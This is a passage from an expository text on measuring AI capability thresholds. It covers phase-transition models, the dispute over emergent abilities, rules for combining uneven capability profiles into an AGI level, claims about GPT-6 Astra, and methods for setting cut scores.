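The mutualism model grows smoothly, but a network whose parts have two states can behave differently. Physicists developed the **Ising model** to explain magnets, in which each particle tends to line up with its neighbors. Van der Maas and colleagues use it for knowledge: each node is a conception that is either right or wrong, and linked conceptions tend to agree. If every node has an equal link to every other, the behavior of a large network reduces approximately to one equation:

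m = tanh(cm + h)

The average state, m, runs from −1, when every node is wrong, to +1, when every node is right. The links have strength c, and h is outside pressure toward the right state, such as teaching. The function tanh is an S-shaped curve that keeps the result between −1 and 1. The network settles at a value of m that satisfies the equation.

With no outside pressure (h = 0), m = 0 is always a solution. Near zero, tanh(cm) is approximately cm, so when c is 0.5, any small departure from zero shrinks by about half each time the equation is applied, and m = 0 is the only solution. When c is 1.5, a small departure grows until the curve flattens enough to stop it. There are then two stable states, at about +0.86 and −0.86, and an unstable one at zero. One stable state becomes two at c = 1.

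The table below shows what happens as an outside pressure slowly rises from −0.4 to 0.4 and then falls again.

| Pressure, h | m with weak links (c = 0.5) | m with strong links (c = 1.5), pressure rising | m with strong links (c = 1.5), pressure falling |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.4 | −0.61 | −0.95 | −0.95 |
| −0.2 | −0.36 | −0.92 | 0.65 |
| 0 | 0 | −0.86 | 0.86 |
| 0.2 | 0.36 | −0.65 | 0.92 |
| 0.4 | 0.61 | 0.95 | 0.95 |

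The weakly linked network changes smoothly as the pressure rises and falls. The strongly linked one stays mostly wrong until the pressure rises to about 0.21, then jumps from −0.58 to 0.92. It then stays mostly right until the pressure falls to −0.21. Van der Maas and colleagues compare this to pushing the middle of a business card sideways. If the card is already bowed from being squeezed from above and below, it resists and then snaps across, but without the squeeze the middle moves smoothly.

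A steep rise is not enough to identify a jump. With c = 0.9, the network has only one state, yet near zero, m changes ten times as fast as h. A researcher with widely spaced measurements could easily mistake that for a break. High correlations between skills don't establish a jump either, because a common cause could also produce them.

For people, a researcher would need to test the same individuals often around the change, increase and decrease the help they receive, and check whether performance switches at a different level of help when help is increasing than when it is decreasing. Memory complicates this, since people may keep succeeding only because they remember the answer.

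AI models allow a cleaner test. A researcher could take two copies of a model, teach a skill to only one of them, and then train both on the same mixture of data until their performance stops changing. The copies will still perform differently if the skill has two stable states under those conditions, but will converge if it has only one. Repeating the experiment with different mixtures would show which ones produce a second stable state. The researcher would need a continuous measure of the skill, because otherwise the scoring rule might create an apparent jump.

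### The dispute over emergent abilities

Scoring rules became central to AI research after Jason Wei and colleagues published *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* in 2022. They called an ability emergent if smaller models lacked it and larger ones had it. In their typical examples, models did no better than random guessing until they reached a certain scale, then did much better. According to *Emergence* (2025), a review of the concept across several sciences, their appendix listed 137 such abilities.

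The word "emergent" soon acquired other meanings. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025) points out that some researchers call an ability emergent if nobody explicitly trained the model to have it. Such an ability could still develop gradually.

In 2023 Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo argued that many of the sudden jumps came from how researchers scored the answers. When a test gives credit only for a completely correct answer, a model that gets steadily closer still scores zero until it gets the whole answer right. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes their finding that accuracy jumped on the all-or-nothing measure, while the probability that models gave to the correct text improved smoothly and predictably.

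A pass mark can make steady improvement look like a sudden jump. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book-length theory of deep learning, shows how this happens when a score grows steadily with the logarithm of scale but the benchmark reports only whether it exceeds a threshold. Suppose models' average score rises from 60 to 80 in steps of 5, individual results vary around the average with a standard deviation of 3, and the pass mark is 70. The pass rates are then about 0, 5, 50, 95 and 100 percent.

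#### A ten-step task

Compounding errors produce a similar curve. Suppose a model must get all ten steps of a task right, and its errors are independent. If it gets each step right with probability p, it completes the task with probability p¹⁰.

| Accuracy on each step | Average number of correct steps | Chance of completing the task |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 8.0 | 0.11 |
| 0.90 | 9.0 | 0.35 |
| 0.95 | 9.5 | 0.60 |
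| 0.99 | 9.9 | 0.90 |

Between the first row and the last, the average number of correct steps rises by less than a quarter, while the chance of completing the task rises more than eightfold. Both columns rise smoothly, but someone who tested only a weak model and a strong one would see one fail and the other succeed. Small tests make the change look even more abrupt. A model with an accuracy of 0.50 on each step completes about one task in a thousand, so a 100-task test will usually record no successes and make the ability look absent.

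### Jumps that survive a change of metric

Schaeffer and colleagues explained a good part of the original evidence, but they didn't show that every ability grows smoothly. They acknowledged that some real discontinuities might exist, and later researchers have looked for them using continuous measures.

In 2024 Du and colleagues compared models by pretraining loss instead of size. On certain tasks, abilities appeared only after the loss fell below a particular value, and this threshold remained when they used continuous measures. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) quotes their new definition, in which an ability is emergent if models with higher loss lack it and models with lower loss have it. That definition doesn't require a jump, since a skill that appears at a certain loss and then improves gradually would qualify. The result is therefore better evidence that an ability starts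 at a certain loss than that there is a break in ability.

Stronger evidence comes from following a single model through training. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of AI models, describes a 2022 study by Olsson and colleagues. They studied in-context learning, a model's ability to use earlier parts of a text to predict what comes next. The team subtracted the prediction error at the 50th token (a word or part of a word) from the error at the 500th to measure how much the extra context helped. The measure is continuous, yet it changed abruptly in a short part of training, between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens. In the same period the models developed "induction heads", components that find an earlier occurrence of a pattern and copy what followed it.

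Olsson and colleagues also altered the models' design to make this mechanism easier to form, and the improvement then came earlier. Single-layer models, which otherwise never learned to use context in this way, now did. This is good evidence that a new mechanism caused the improvement. The abrupt improvement appeared only as a small bump in the models' total prediction error, so a real change can be hard to see in an overall measure.

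But an abrupt change in performance doesn't mean that the underlying mechanism appeared abruptly. In "grokking", a small network trained on a problem such as modular arithmetic (in which numbers wrap around, as on a clock) first memorizes its examples and does little better than chance on new ones. Much later, its accuracy on new problems rises sharply. Neel Nanda and colleagues found in 2023 that the mechanism for solving new problems had been growing gradually throughout the plateau. Performance jumped when this mechanism became dominant and the network discarded its memorized answers. Barez and colleagues caution that researchers haven't shown that the numerical findings carry over to the training of large language models. In other experiments, on induction heads, many components improved gradually while their combined effect changed sharply.

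*Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports simultaneous breaks in several continuous measures, including word length and vocabulary, and interprets them as a real reorganization of the model. The agreement between measures is useful but isn't fully independent confirmation, because they all describe text produced by the same small models.

The dispute has therefore narrowed. Barez and colleagues conclude that the choice of metric explains some reported jumps but not all of them, since sharp changes also appear in continuous measures, in the errors on individual examples and in models' internal structure. Researchers still don't know which changes in behavior reflect a new mechanism. Most of the evidence for sharp changes concerns particular skills at particular moments in training. A model's total prediction error can still fall smoothly if it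 learns many skills abruptly but at different times.

A real jump may still be predictable. Charlie Snell and colleagues found in 2024 that training a model further on a task made the ability appear in weaker models than it otherwise would. By measuring how this shift depended on the amount of extra training, they could predict whether the ability would appear in models trained with up to four times as much computing power. However, Barez and colleagues note that in nearly all studies of internal warning signs, researchers identified the sign only after they knew when the ability had appeared. Models generally acquire abilities at similar stages across repeated training runs, but some runs differ substantially, so a forecast from a single run can fail.

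### When smooth ability has steep consequences

An all-or-nothing score that exaggerates a jump in ability can still be a good measure of usefulness or danger, because people who use AI often need the whole task done. A program that fails at the last of ten steps may be useless to its owner, and an attacker who completes only nine of the ten steps in a break-in gets nothing. What matters to them is the chance of completing the whole task, which rises steeply even though accuracy on each step improves gradually.

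Where the steep part falls depends on the situation. An ordinary user who can't check the result may need a model that succeeds on the first try, which requires high accuracy on every step. An attacker who can make 20 independent attempts and needs only one success has a 90 percent chance of succeeding with a model whose accuracy on each step is 0.80, a 44 percent chance at 0.70 and an 11 percent chance at 0.60. A benchmark that allows one attempt would score these three models at 11, 3 and 1 percent, so the danger could rise sharply while the published score still looked negligible.

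Models can also recover from mistakes. If a model with an accuracy of 0.90 on each step learns to find and fix half of its errors, its effective accuracy rises to 0.95, and its chance of completing the task rises from 35 to 60 percent. A developer could get the same effect without changing the model by adding software that checks each step.

Consequences don't always rise steeply at a particular point. A half-finished translation can save a human translator hours, and its value may rise smoothly with its quality. Toffalini and colleagues cite evidence that difficulties in daily life increase continuously with the severity of ADHD symptoms, with no threshold at which they begin. They still think clinicians can justify a cutoff by the severity of those difficulties and the expected benefit of treatment. Finding a steep rise in the consequences of an AI system's capabilities would require testing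 the system on complete tasks, with the number of attempts, the tools and the human help that a real user or attacker would have.

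## Combining an uneven profile into one level

AI systems often do very well at difficult tasks and badly at others that most people find easy, an unevenness researchers call **jaggedness**. A framework that rates each ability separately can ignore it, but one that assigns a single level has to combine a profile of scores into one result, and the rule it uses can affect that result as much as the scores do.

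### Averages, minimums and peaks

Averaging lets a strength offset a weakness, as when a high mark in history makes up for a low one in physics. A minimum rule requires an adequate score in every area, so a learner driver who parks perfectly but ignores red lights fails the test. A peak rule uses only the highest score, so one high score is enough to set the level, however low the others are.

Suppose a system scores 100 in nine domains and 0 in a tenth. The arithmetic mean is (9 × 100 + 0)/10 = 90. The geometric mean, which is the tenth root of the product of the scores, is 0 because one score is 0. The minimum is also 0, and the maximum is 100.

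| Profile | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Minimum | Peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nine scores of 100, one of 0 | 90 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| One score of 100, nine of 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Ten scores of 90 | 90 | 90 | 90 | 90 |

The first two systems are very different, but only the arithmetic mean distinguishes them. It does not distinguish the first from the third, even though the third has no serious weakness.

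A framework can also require a system to meet a standard in most domains. "Levels of AGI" does this but doesn't specify how many domains count as most. This approach tolerates a few weaknesses but treats them all alike, so a system that falls short in reasoning could get the same level as one that falls short in musical judgment.

The rules also require different kinds of scale. An arithmetic mean assumes that ten points are worth the same in every domain. A geometric mean needs a true zero, so it makes no sense for IQ scores or the Epoch Capabilities Index, whose zero points are arbitrary. Minimums and peaks require only that scores can be ranked across domains, which is one reason designers like human percentiles.

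### The AGI Score

*A Definition of AGI* (Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, October 2025) averages scores across ten broad abilities adapted from CHC theory. Each ability is worth up to 10 points, and a total of 100 means AGI.

| Domain (10 points each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
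| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

The framework specifies tasks and gives examples but has no fixed set of questions. People grade the systems by hand with the best tests available, and the team expects scores to vary somewhat between graders.

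Three of the ten domains concern memory. The storage tests check whether a system retains something from an earlier session, such as the name of a person it met yesterday or a formatting rule from earlier in the week. GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored 0. In the retrieval domain, both earned 4 of the 6 points for producing ideas and words fluently, and none of the 4 for avoiding made-up facts. Working memory covers text, sound, images and combinations of them. GPT-5 did no better than GPT-4 on the text part. It can handle much longer documents, but that gain counts toward the reading score.

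The team calls some popular remedies "capability contortions", in which a strength hides a weakness. For example, a developer can put an entire codebase into a model's context window, the text it can take in at once. This partly replaces long-term memory, but it is expensive and fails when a task depends on weeks of experience. Similarly, connecting a model to a search engine reduces made-up facts but doesn't give the model any memory of its own past work.

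Speed consists of ten small tests worth one point each, so it counts for as much as reasoning. Both models earned points for reading, writing and simple arithmetic, and none for tasks such as reacting to an image or moving a pointer. Faster chips could raise a system's AGI Score without any change to the model, and it seems odd to count that as progress toward general intelligence.

The paper compares a mind to an engine whose weakest parts limit its power, but it adds up the ability scores, so a high score in one can offset a low score in another. It acknowledges this problem, warning that a system with a total of 90 but a zero for memory storage would have a kind of amnesia. It recommends publishing the profile alongside the total, and describes equal weights as one of many possible choices.

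A total of 100 requires full marks in every domain, so the arithmetic mean, the geometric mean and the minimum all equal 100. Defining AGI as a score of 100 is therefore equivalent to a minimum rule. The rule is demanding because the team associates 100 with mastery of every tested area, not merely with a college degree. Averaging affects only how close to AGI a system below 100 appears. GPT-5's score of 57 means it had completed 57% of a checklist, and there is no reason to think the remaining 43 points will be equally hard.

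### Replacing the average with a family of means

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, argues that general intelligence requires "coherent sufficiency", meaning that no essential ability is very weak. The proposed measure uses the generalized mean, which has an adjustable exponent p:

M_p = ((s_1^p + s_2^p + … + s_n^p)/n)^(1/p)

Here, s_1 to s_n are the scores in n domains. Lower values of p give weak scores more influence. For a system with scores of 90 and 10, the results are as follows.

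| Exponent p | Name | Result for 90 and 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Very large | Peak | 90 |
| 1 | Arithmetic mean | 50 |
| Approaching 0 | Geometric mean | 30 |
| −1 | Harmonic mean | 18 |
| Very negative | Minimum | 10 |

All three combination rules thus belong to one family, in which p sets how far a strength may offset a weakness. Fourati averages the results for every p between −1 and 1 rather than picking a single value. GPT-5 scores 24 on this integrated measure and GPT-4 scores 7, compared with arithmetic means of 58 and 27 in the same paper. The 58 comes from an earlier version of the AGI Score.

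The measure is meant to expose zeros, but it handles them poorly. If any score is 0, every mean with p at or below 0 is also 0. Fourati therefore replaces zeros with a tiny floor value, without which GPT-5's published geometric mean would be 0 instead of 16. The published figure matches a floor of one millionth of full marks. A floor of one hundredth, which is probably closer to the precision of hand grading, would raise the geometric mean to about 39 and the integrated score to about 36. The scores therefore depend heavily on a constant that most readers would never notice.

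The same sensitivity can make trivial progress look like a breakthrough. If GPT-5's memory storage score rose from a true 0 to 1 out of 100, its geometric mean would rise from 0 to 39, while its arithmetic mean would rise by a tenth of a point. Fourati considers a larger improvement, from 0 to 30, which with the current scores would add 3 points to the arithmetic mean and bring the geometric mean to 54. A developer could therefore raise the geometric mean sharply by adding only a rudimentary memory feature.

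Strict means also fall as an analyst divides ability more finely. Fourati recalculated the scores within each domain and found that GPT-5's auditory processing dropped from 60 to almost zero, because the model had full marks for recognizing speech but zeros for rhythm, musical judgment and distinguishing the sounds within words. On-the-spot reasoning fell from 70 to 19. Fourati takes this as evidence that the original domain scores are inflated. The result also depends on how many parts the analyst divides ability into, because each additional part is another chance for a score of zero.

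Fourati cites results from outside tests as support. Versions of GPT-5 scored about 10 and 18 percent on ARC-AGI-2, a test of unfamiliar visual puzzles, which is closer to the model's score of 24 than to its arithmetic mean. GPT-4's score of 7 is likewise close to its 6 percent on a difficult reasoning test. These matches are weak evidence because the percentage of correct answers depends on how hard the questions are. An easier set of puzzles would have matched a different mean.

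The full curve of M_p is more useful than the integrated score. If a system's result barely changes between p = 1 and p = −1, readers don't need to decide how far strengths should compensate for weaknesses, but if it drops sharply, they should look at the profile.

### Weighting abilities by how they support one another

Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, keeps the average but objects to weighting all abilities equally. A slow system can still learn and reason over time, but one that retains nothing can't build on its experience. Reynolds borrows the idea of a "homeostatic property cluster" from the philosophy of biology. This is a set of properties that occur together because some mechanism keeps them together, as reproduction and shared ancestry do for the traits of a species. If intelligence is such a cluster, the abilities that hold the others together should get more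 weight.

The proposed weight for each ability is

w_i = λ g_i + (1 − λ) s_i

Here g_i is the ability's loading on *g* in human studies, and s_i is a judgment about how many other abilities depend on it. Reynolds rescales both to add up to 1 across the ten domains. The constant λ, between 0.6 and 0.9, sets how much to trust the human data. An evaluator would report the result for the whole range of λ, next to the equal-weight score, and treat a difference of more than 10 points as a warning that the weights matter.

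Reynolds offers an illustrative set of weights: 14 percent for reasoning, 13 each for general knowledge and mathematics, 12 each for working memory and for reading and writing, 8 each for visual and auditory processing, 7 each for memory storage and retrieval, and 6 for speed. These weights raise GPT-5's score from 57 to about 64. They also reduce the penalty for amnesia, the problem Reynolds begins by criticizing, because a system with a 0 in memory storage and full marks elsewhere would score 93 instead of 90.

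The human loadings are probably the reason. Nearly everyone in the samples used to estimate them can form lasting memories, so the data show almost nothing about how other abilities change when this one is missing, and an ability can have a modest loading even if it is indispensable.

Reynolds presents the weights as a starting point and suggests that researchers could get better evidence by deliberately weakening one ability in an AI system and measuring how much the others decline. They can't ethically do this to people. The experiment would show whether memory storage supports all the other abilities in a machine, and the answer might differ between designs.

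The paper also proposes testing whether abilities last. An evaluator teaches a system something, then retests it after one, three and seven days in sessions without access to the earlier conversation. A system that scores 80 at first and then 60, 40 and 20 has kept 75, 50 and 25 percent of its initial score, for an average retention score of 0.50. Two other measures assess whether the profile keeps its shape under changed conditions and whether the system corrects its errors when it tries again. Reynolds combines the three with a geometric mean, so results of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.2 give about 0.55, compared with an arithmetic mean of 0.67. Strong reasoning can therefore compensate for missing memory in the ability score, but compensation among the stability measures is limited.

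### Profiles with no total

In Google DeepMind's cognitive framework of March 2026, Burnell and colleagues propose reporting a percentile for each of the ten faculties, with an estimate of its uncertainty, and no overall score. They want test questions kept private, so that developers cannot train on them, and results checked independently. Good tests don't yet exist for several faculties, including attention, learning, metacognition and social cognition.

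They treat speed differently from the AGI Score. They would measure it for every task but leave it off the list of faculties because it depends partly on hardware and network connections. They also prefer to test a whole system with its built-in tools, so a product that saves notes between sessions could get credit for memory under their framework. *A Definition of AGI* might call the same notes a contortion.

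Leaving out a total avoids counting some weaknesses twice. An equal-weight average would do this because two of the faculties, problem solving and social cognition, are combinations of the other eight. But the framework still uses a combination rule to interpret a profile. It is a minimum rule, under which a system below people in even one faculty "cannot match the generality of human intelligence".

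A minimum rule is stricter than it sounds, because it holds machines to a standard that most people, whose abilities are also uneven, would fail. One example profile is a system above the human median in all ten faculties. If the ten abilities were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would be above the median in all of them. If scores followed a bell curve and every pair of abilities correlated at 0.5, which is roughly what human tests show, the figure would be one in 11. On that second estimate, a machine that narrowly cleared the median everywhere would be a better all-rounder than about 90 percent of the people in the comparison group.

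Burnell and colleagues acknowledge that researchers don't yet know what a weakness in one faculty means in practice. They expect long tasks to be hard for a system that can't plan, but they say such links still need evidence. They also insist that anyone deploying a system should test it on the actual work, whatever its profile.

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) also reports levels by domain. Its AI Capability Indicators, released in a trial version in June 2025, have nine scales, including language, problem solving, vision and robotic intelligence. Each scale has five levels, and the highest corresponds to full human performance. Separate scales suit governments that want to know about a particular kind of work, because an education ministry and a transport ministry can consult different ones. However, the levels are ordered categories, and the step from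 2 to 3 in language may differ in size from the same step in vision, so averaging them into an overall "level 2.5" wrongly treats labels as quantities.

### Measuring the unevenness itself

Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, propose a number for how uneven a profile is. They first convert each score to a z-score, the distance from the human average in standard deviations:

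z_i = (x_i − μ_i)/σ_i

The model's score on task i is x_i, and μ_i and σ_i are the human average and standard deviation. They cap each z-score at a limit such as 3 in either direction, so that a calculator-like superhuman skill doesn't swamp everything else. The jaggedness index J is the standard deviation of the capped z-scores around their own average, z̄:

J = √((1/N) × Σ(z_i − z̄)²)

A system that performs equally well on everything, relative to people, has a J of 0. The paper's example uses two Google models and two tests, the AIME, a 15-question mathematics competition, and ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles. People averaged 6.24 questions on the AIME (standard deviation 3.5) and 64.2 percent on ARC-AGI-1 (standard deviation 22.8).

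| Model | AIME 2025 | ARC-AGI-1 | Average z-score | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13.20 (z = 1.99) | 41% (z = −1.02) | 0.49 | 1.50 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 14.25 (z = 2.29) | 75% (z = 0.47) | 1.38 | 0.91 |

With two tests, J is half the difference between the z-scores. The newer model appears smoother, mainly because it caught up on the puzzles. But its mathematics score also had little room to rise. Full marks on the AIME correspond to a z-score of only 2.50, so any large improvement on the puzzles had to reduce J. Perfect scores on both tests would still give a J of 0.47, because human scores are distributed differently on the two tests.

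The mathematics baseline also comes from students good enough to enter the competition, while the puzzle baseline comes from a more general group. Against ordinary adults, both models' mathematics scores would probably hit the cap of 3, which would raise J to 2.01 and 1.26. The team presents the figures as an illustration of the method, and they shouldn't be used to measure either model.

J can't replace a level, because it doesn't show whether the unusual score is high or low. A system with nine z-scores of 2 and one of −2 has a J of 1.2, and so does a system with nine of −2 and one of 2. The first is very strong overall with one gap, while the second is weak overall with one very strong skill.

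The choice of domains also affects the index. In the jaggedness paper, Morris and colleagues consider using ten to twenty cognitive abilities, practical skills such as coding, or the tasks people give to AI systems as domains. A European catalog of professional skills has about 14,000 entries, and no person or AI system would pass all of them, as a minimum rule would require.

The paper usefully separates two uses of a profile. It takes the floor of a system's abilities as its level of AGI, but notes that companies' safety frameworks look for spikes in particular dangerous capabilities. A rising floor could make dangerous spikes more likely, because a complicated attack needs reasoning, coding and specialist knowledge together. The paper offers this as a hypothesis, and also suggests that jagged systems will mostly assist human workers while smoother ones may replace them. Neither idea has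 much evidence yet.

### What hierarchical and network models support

A hierarchical model supports a weighted average. If *g* is a common cause, every test measures the same quantity imperfectly, and averaging cancels some of the errors. For tests with equal spread and a single factor, the best weight for each test is proportional to λ/(1 − λ²), where λ is now the test's loading. The invented tests of vocabulary, pattern puzzles, arithmetic and recalling digits had loadings of 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5, so their weights would be about 43, 26, 18 and 13 percent.

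Those weights give the best estimate of *g* from that battery, and a different battery would produce different ones. They don't reflect how useful or dangerous each ability is. The psychometric model is also a poor justification for combining scores when a profile is extremely uneven. If nine thermometers in a room read 20 degrees and the tenth reads −40, a sensible person concludes that the tenth is broken or measuring something else, and doesn't average all ten to get 14 degrees. Similarly, if an AI model gets full marks in mathematics and zero in memory storage, we should doubt that both scores reflect a single quantity.

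A network model supports reporting a profile rather than a total, and it supports a minimum rule only where one ability is a prerequisite for another. Fourati argues that the positive manifold implies mutual reinforcement, so a measure should penalize imbalance. But a common cause would produce the same correlations, and mutual reinforcement need not create bottlenecks. In the earlier example of mutualism, vocabulary settled at 1.25 with help from reasoning. If the limit on reasoning fell almost to zero, vocabulary would still reach 1.04.

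The network's links have no direction, so they don't determine the weights either. Even a complete causal map wouldn't determine them, because they depend on what the total is for. A hospital that wants to transcribe conversations would give nearly all the weight to speech recognition, and someone worried about cyberattacks would have no reason to average at all. A designer has to justify these choices by the purpose they serve.

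### GPT-6 Astra and the claims of September 2026

The arguments over GPT-6 Astra show how much depends on these choices. *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (Fried, 2026) reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, personally believed the company had reached AGI but left users to decide whether Astra qualified. When asked whether this was a formal declaration, Brockman replied that AGI was no longer a contractual trigger, referring to an earlier agreement with Microsoft. He called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept". *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026) quotes the exchange and concludes that AGI has become a marketing term.

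Days later Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, went further and declared that "AGI has arrived" (Revell, 2026, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*). Nvidia is a major partner of OpenAI. According to AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), neither executive named a definition, a test or a standard of evidence.

Others did have standards but reached different verdicts on the same model. In Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026), Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, said he expected to find "trivial things that an eight-year-old can do" that Astra couldn't. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, who had already counted the chatbots of 2023 as AGI, told Musser that AGI came with language models because people could ask them to do an open-ended range of things.

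| Standard | How it treats an uneven profile | Verdict on Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Agüera y Arcas | Breadth is enough, even at a low level | AGI, like earlier language models |
| Walsh | One childish failure is enough to disqualify | Very probably not AGI |
| ARC-AGI-3, a test of learning in unfamiliar environments | Covers one part of intelligence | Nearly perfect in one setup, but its makers don't claim that Astra is AGI |
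| OpenAI's "critical" cybersecurity threshold | One dangerous peak is enough | Reached |

If Astra had full marks in nine domains but still had no long-term memory storage, its AGI Score would be 90. That could be reported as 90 percent of AGI, even though Astra would not meet the definition of AGI on which the score is based.

The psychologist Gary Marcus and the policy researcher Miles Brundage had proposed a counting rule in which success on at least eight of ten very different tasks would be strong evidence of generality. Marcus cited this rule in reply to Huang. A system can fail any two of the tasks and still pass, so it could pass even if Walsh's eight-year-old beat it at something.

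Astra's published results don't establish a single level because they have no common scale, so a score of 41 percent on one test could be more impressive than 73 percent on another. AGI Society lists 97.6 percent on the hardest tier of the mathematics test FrontierMath, 72.6 percent on a test of operating a computer, 57.9 percent on tasks in a command-line terminal and 41.4 percent on AutomationBench. The average of these four scores is 67 percent, the minimum is 41 and the maximum is 98. Comparing any of these numbers with a person's ability would require human scores on the same tasks.

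Another easy mistake is to combine results from different systems in one profile. Within days of the AGI claims, OpenAI announced that an internal model had solved the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. The internal model, which was more capable than Astra, produced the proof, and Astra formalized and checked it. A profile that combined the internal model's mathematics score with Astra's computer skills would describe a system that nobody had tested.

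The weights are also disputed. OpenAI's charter refers to "most economically valuable work", which in effect weights abilities by what the economy pays for. Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, told Information Age that this favors productivity over qualities like care and ethical judgment, and asked why economic value should define general intelligence. Under this weighting, the same model could be rated differently in another society, or in the same society after wages change.

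OpenAI could restrict Astra without settling how to combine its uneven abilities into one level. According to Fried, the company had determined that the model might be able to find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. It slowed the release to add safety testing and limited the strongest cybersecurity capabilities to a small group of trusted testers. Even many basic failures in other areas would not have made those capabilities safer.

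## Setting a cut score and allowing for error

A threshold describes an amount of ability, but evaluators see only test scores, so someone has to choose a cut score, the score that counts as crossing the threshold. *Standard setting I Traditional Methods* (2025), a training module from the National Council on Measurement in Education, credits Michael Kane with the same distinction in educational testing, between the lowest adequate level of performance and the point on the scale that represents it. A scheme can get either the threshold or the cut score wrong. For example, it might define a dangerous skill sensibly but set the cut score so high that many systems with that skill fail to reach it.

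### The Angoff and bookmark methods

In the process Zieky and Perie describe in *A Primer on Setting Cut Scores on Tests of Educational Achievement*, policymakers first state which decisions the cut score will support and what harm it might do. They then choose the levels, preferably no more than three or four because finer distinctions are hard to make, and subject experts describe what a person at each level can do. A panel of 10 to 15 judges then estimates the score that a *borderline* test-taker, the weakest one who still deserves to pass, would get.

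The psychologist William Angoff described one way of doing this in 1971:

1. The judges agree on what a borderline test-taker knows and can do.
2. For each question, each judge estimates the probability that such a person would answer correctly. Judges who dislike probabilities can imagine 100 borderline people and guess how many would succeed.
3. Judges with very different estimates explain their reasons, and everyone may revise.
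4. The organizers add up each judge's probabilities, which gives the total score that judge expects from a borderline person.
5. They combine the totals using the mean, the median, or a trimmed mean that leaves out the most extreme judges.

Here is an invented example with five questions and three judges.

| Question | Judge A | Judge B | Judge C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.95 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.75 |
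| 3 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| 4 | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| 5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| **Expected score** | **3.00** | **2.70** | **3.40** |

The average is 3.03 out of 5, so the cut score is about 61 percent. Because the judges disagree, the cut score has its own error. In writing on the Angoff method, Ricker uses the standard deviation of the judges' totals as the standard error, which here is 0.35 of a question, or 7 percentage points. That seems too large for a panel's average, since individual differences partly cancel. With 12 judges and the same spread, the standard error of the average would be 7/√12, or about 2 points.

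The bookmark method needs a test whose questions already have difficulty estimates from item response theory. The organizers print the questions in a booklet from easiest to hardest. Each judge works through the booklet, asking whether a borderline test-taker would probably get each question right, and places a bookmark at the first "no". The judges can move their bookmarks after a discussion, and the organizers usually take the median position.

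The method's developers defined "probably" as a probability of at least 0.67. The choice affects the cut score. On a scale like the Epoch Capabilities Index, a system with a capability of 140 has a 50 percent chance of correctly answering a question with a difficulty of 140 and a slope of 0.1. The chance rises to 67 percent at a capability of about 147 and 80 percent at about 154. If the judges leave their bookmarks in the same place, changing the definition from 50 to 80 percent therefore raises the cut score by 14 points. For comparison, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 are 20 points apart on that index.

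#### Why the result is a decision

Zieky and Perie write that there is no "true" cut score that even a perfect panel could find. Competence varies continuously, different panels produce different numbers, and policymakers can then adjust a panel's number for their own reasons. *Standard setting I Traditional Methods* quotes the measurement specialist Gregory Cizek, who likewise defines standard setting as following a rational, consistent and explicit procedure, without mentioning a true boundary.

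Some cut scores are still better than others. A panel can misunderstand its task, and a cut score can fail people whom every teacher considers competent. Zieky and Perie recommend showing judges how real test-takers performed, recording every step so that someone could defend it years later, and checking afterwards whether the cut score delivered the expected benefits.

AI developers could use the same procedures, but their judges would be less familiar with borderline cases. Teachers have met many borderline pupils, but nobody has much experience with an AI system that is only just capable of helping someone build a weapon, so estimates of how it would answer a particular question are partly guesses. When the data exist, Zieky and Perie prefer the *contrasting groups* method, which avoids this problem. Judges sort real test-takers into qualified and unqualified without seeing their scores,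 and the organizers find the score at which the two groups are equally common. For AI, evaluators could sort models by whether they gave real help in supervised trials and then find the benchmark score that best separates the two groups. However, they would need enough models near the boundary, and many of the available models are closely related.

### The IQ line in death-penalty law

United States courts have argued about a cut score on a psychometric scale for more than two decades. In *Atkins v. Virginia* (2002), the Supreme Court held that the constitutional ban on cruel and unusual punishments forbids executing people with intellectual disability, but it left the states to work out how to apply the rule. Clinicians diagnose the condition by three criteria: significantly below-average intellectual functioning, serious difficulty adapting to everyday life, and onset during childhood.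 An IQ of about 70, two standard deviations below the average, had become the usual marker for the first criterion. This cutoff is a convention, since the evidence for a distinct group on the IQ scale concerns people with much lower scores.

Florida treated an IQ score of 70 as an exact limit. Freddie Lee Hall, who had been sentenced to death for murder, had admissible scores between 71 and 80, so state law barred him from presenting any further evidence of intellectual disability, although his teachers had repeatedly identified him as disabled. In *Hall v. Florida* (2014), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that this rule was unconstitutional because it ignored the test's measurement error.

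#### The standard error of measurement

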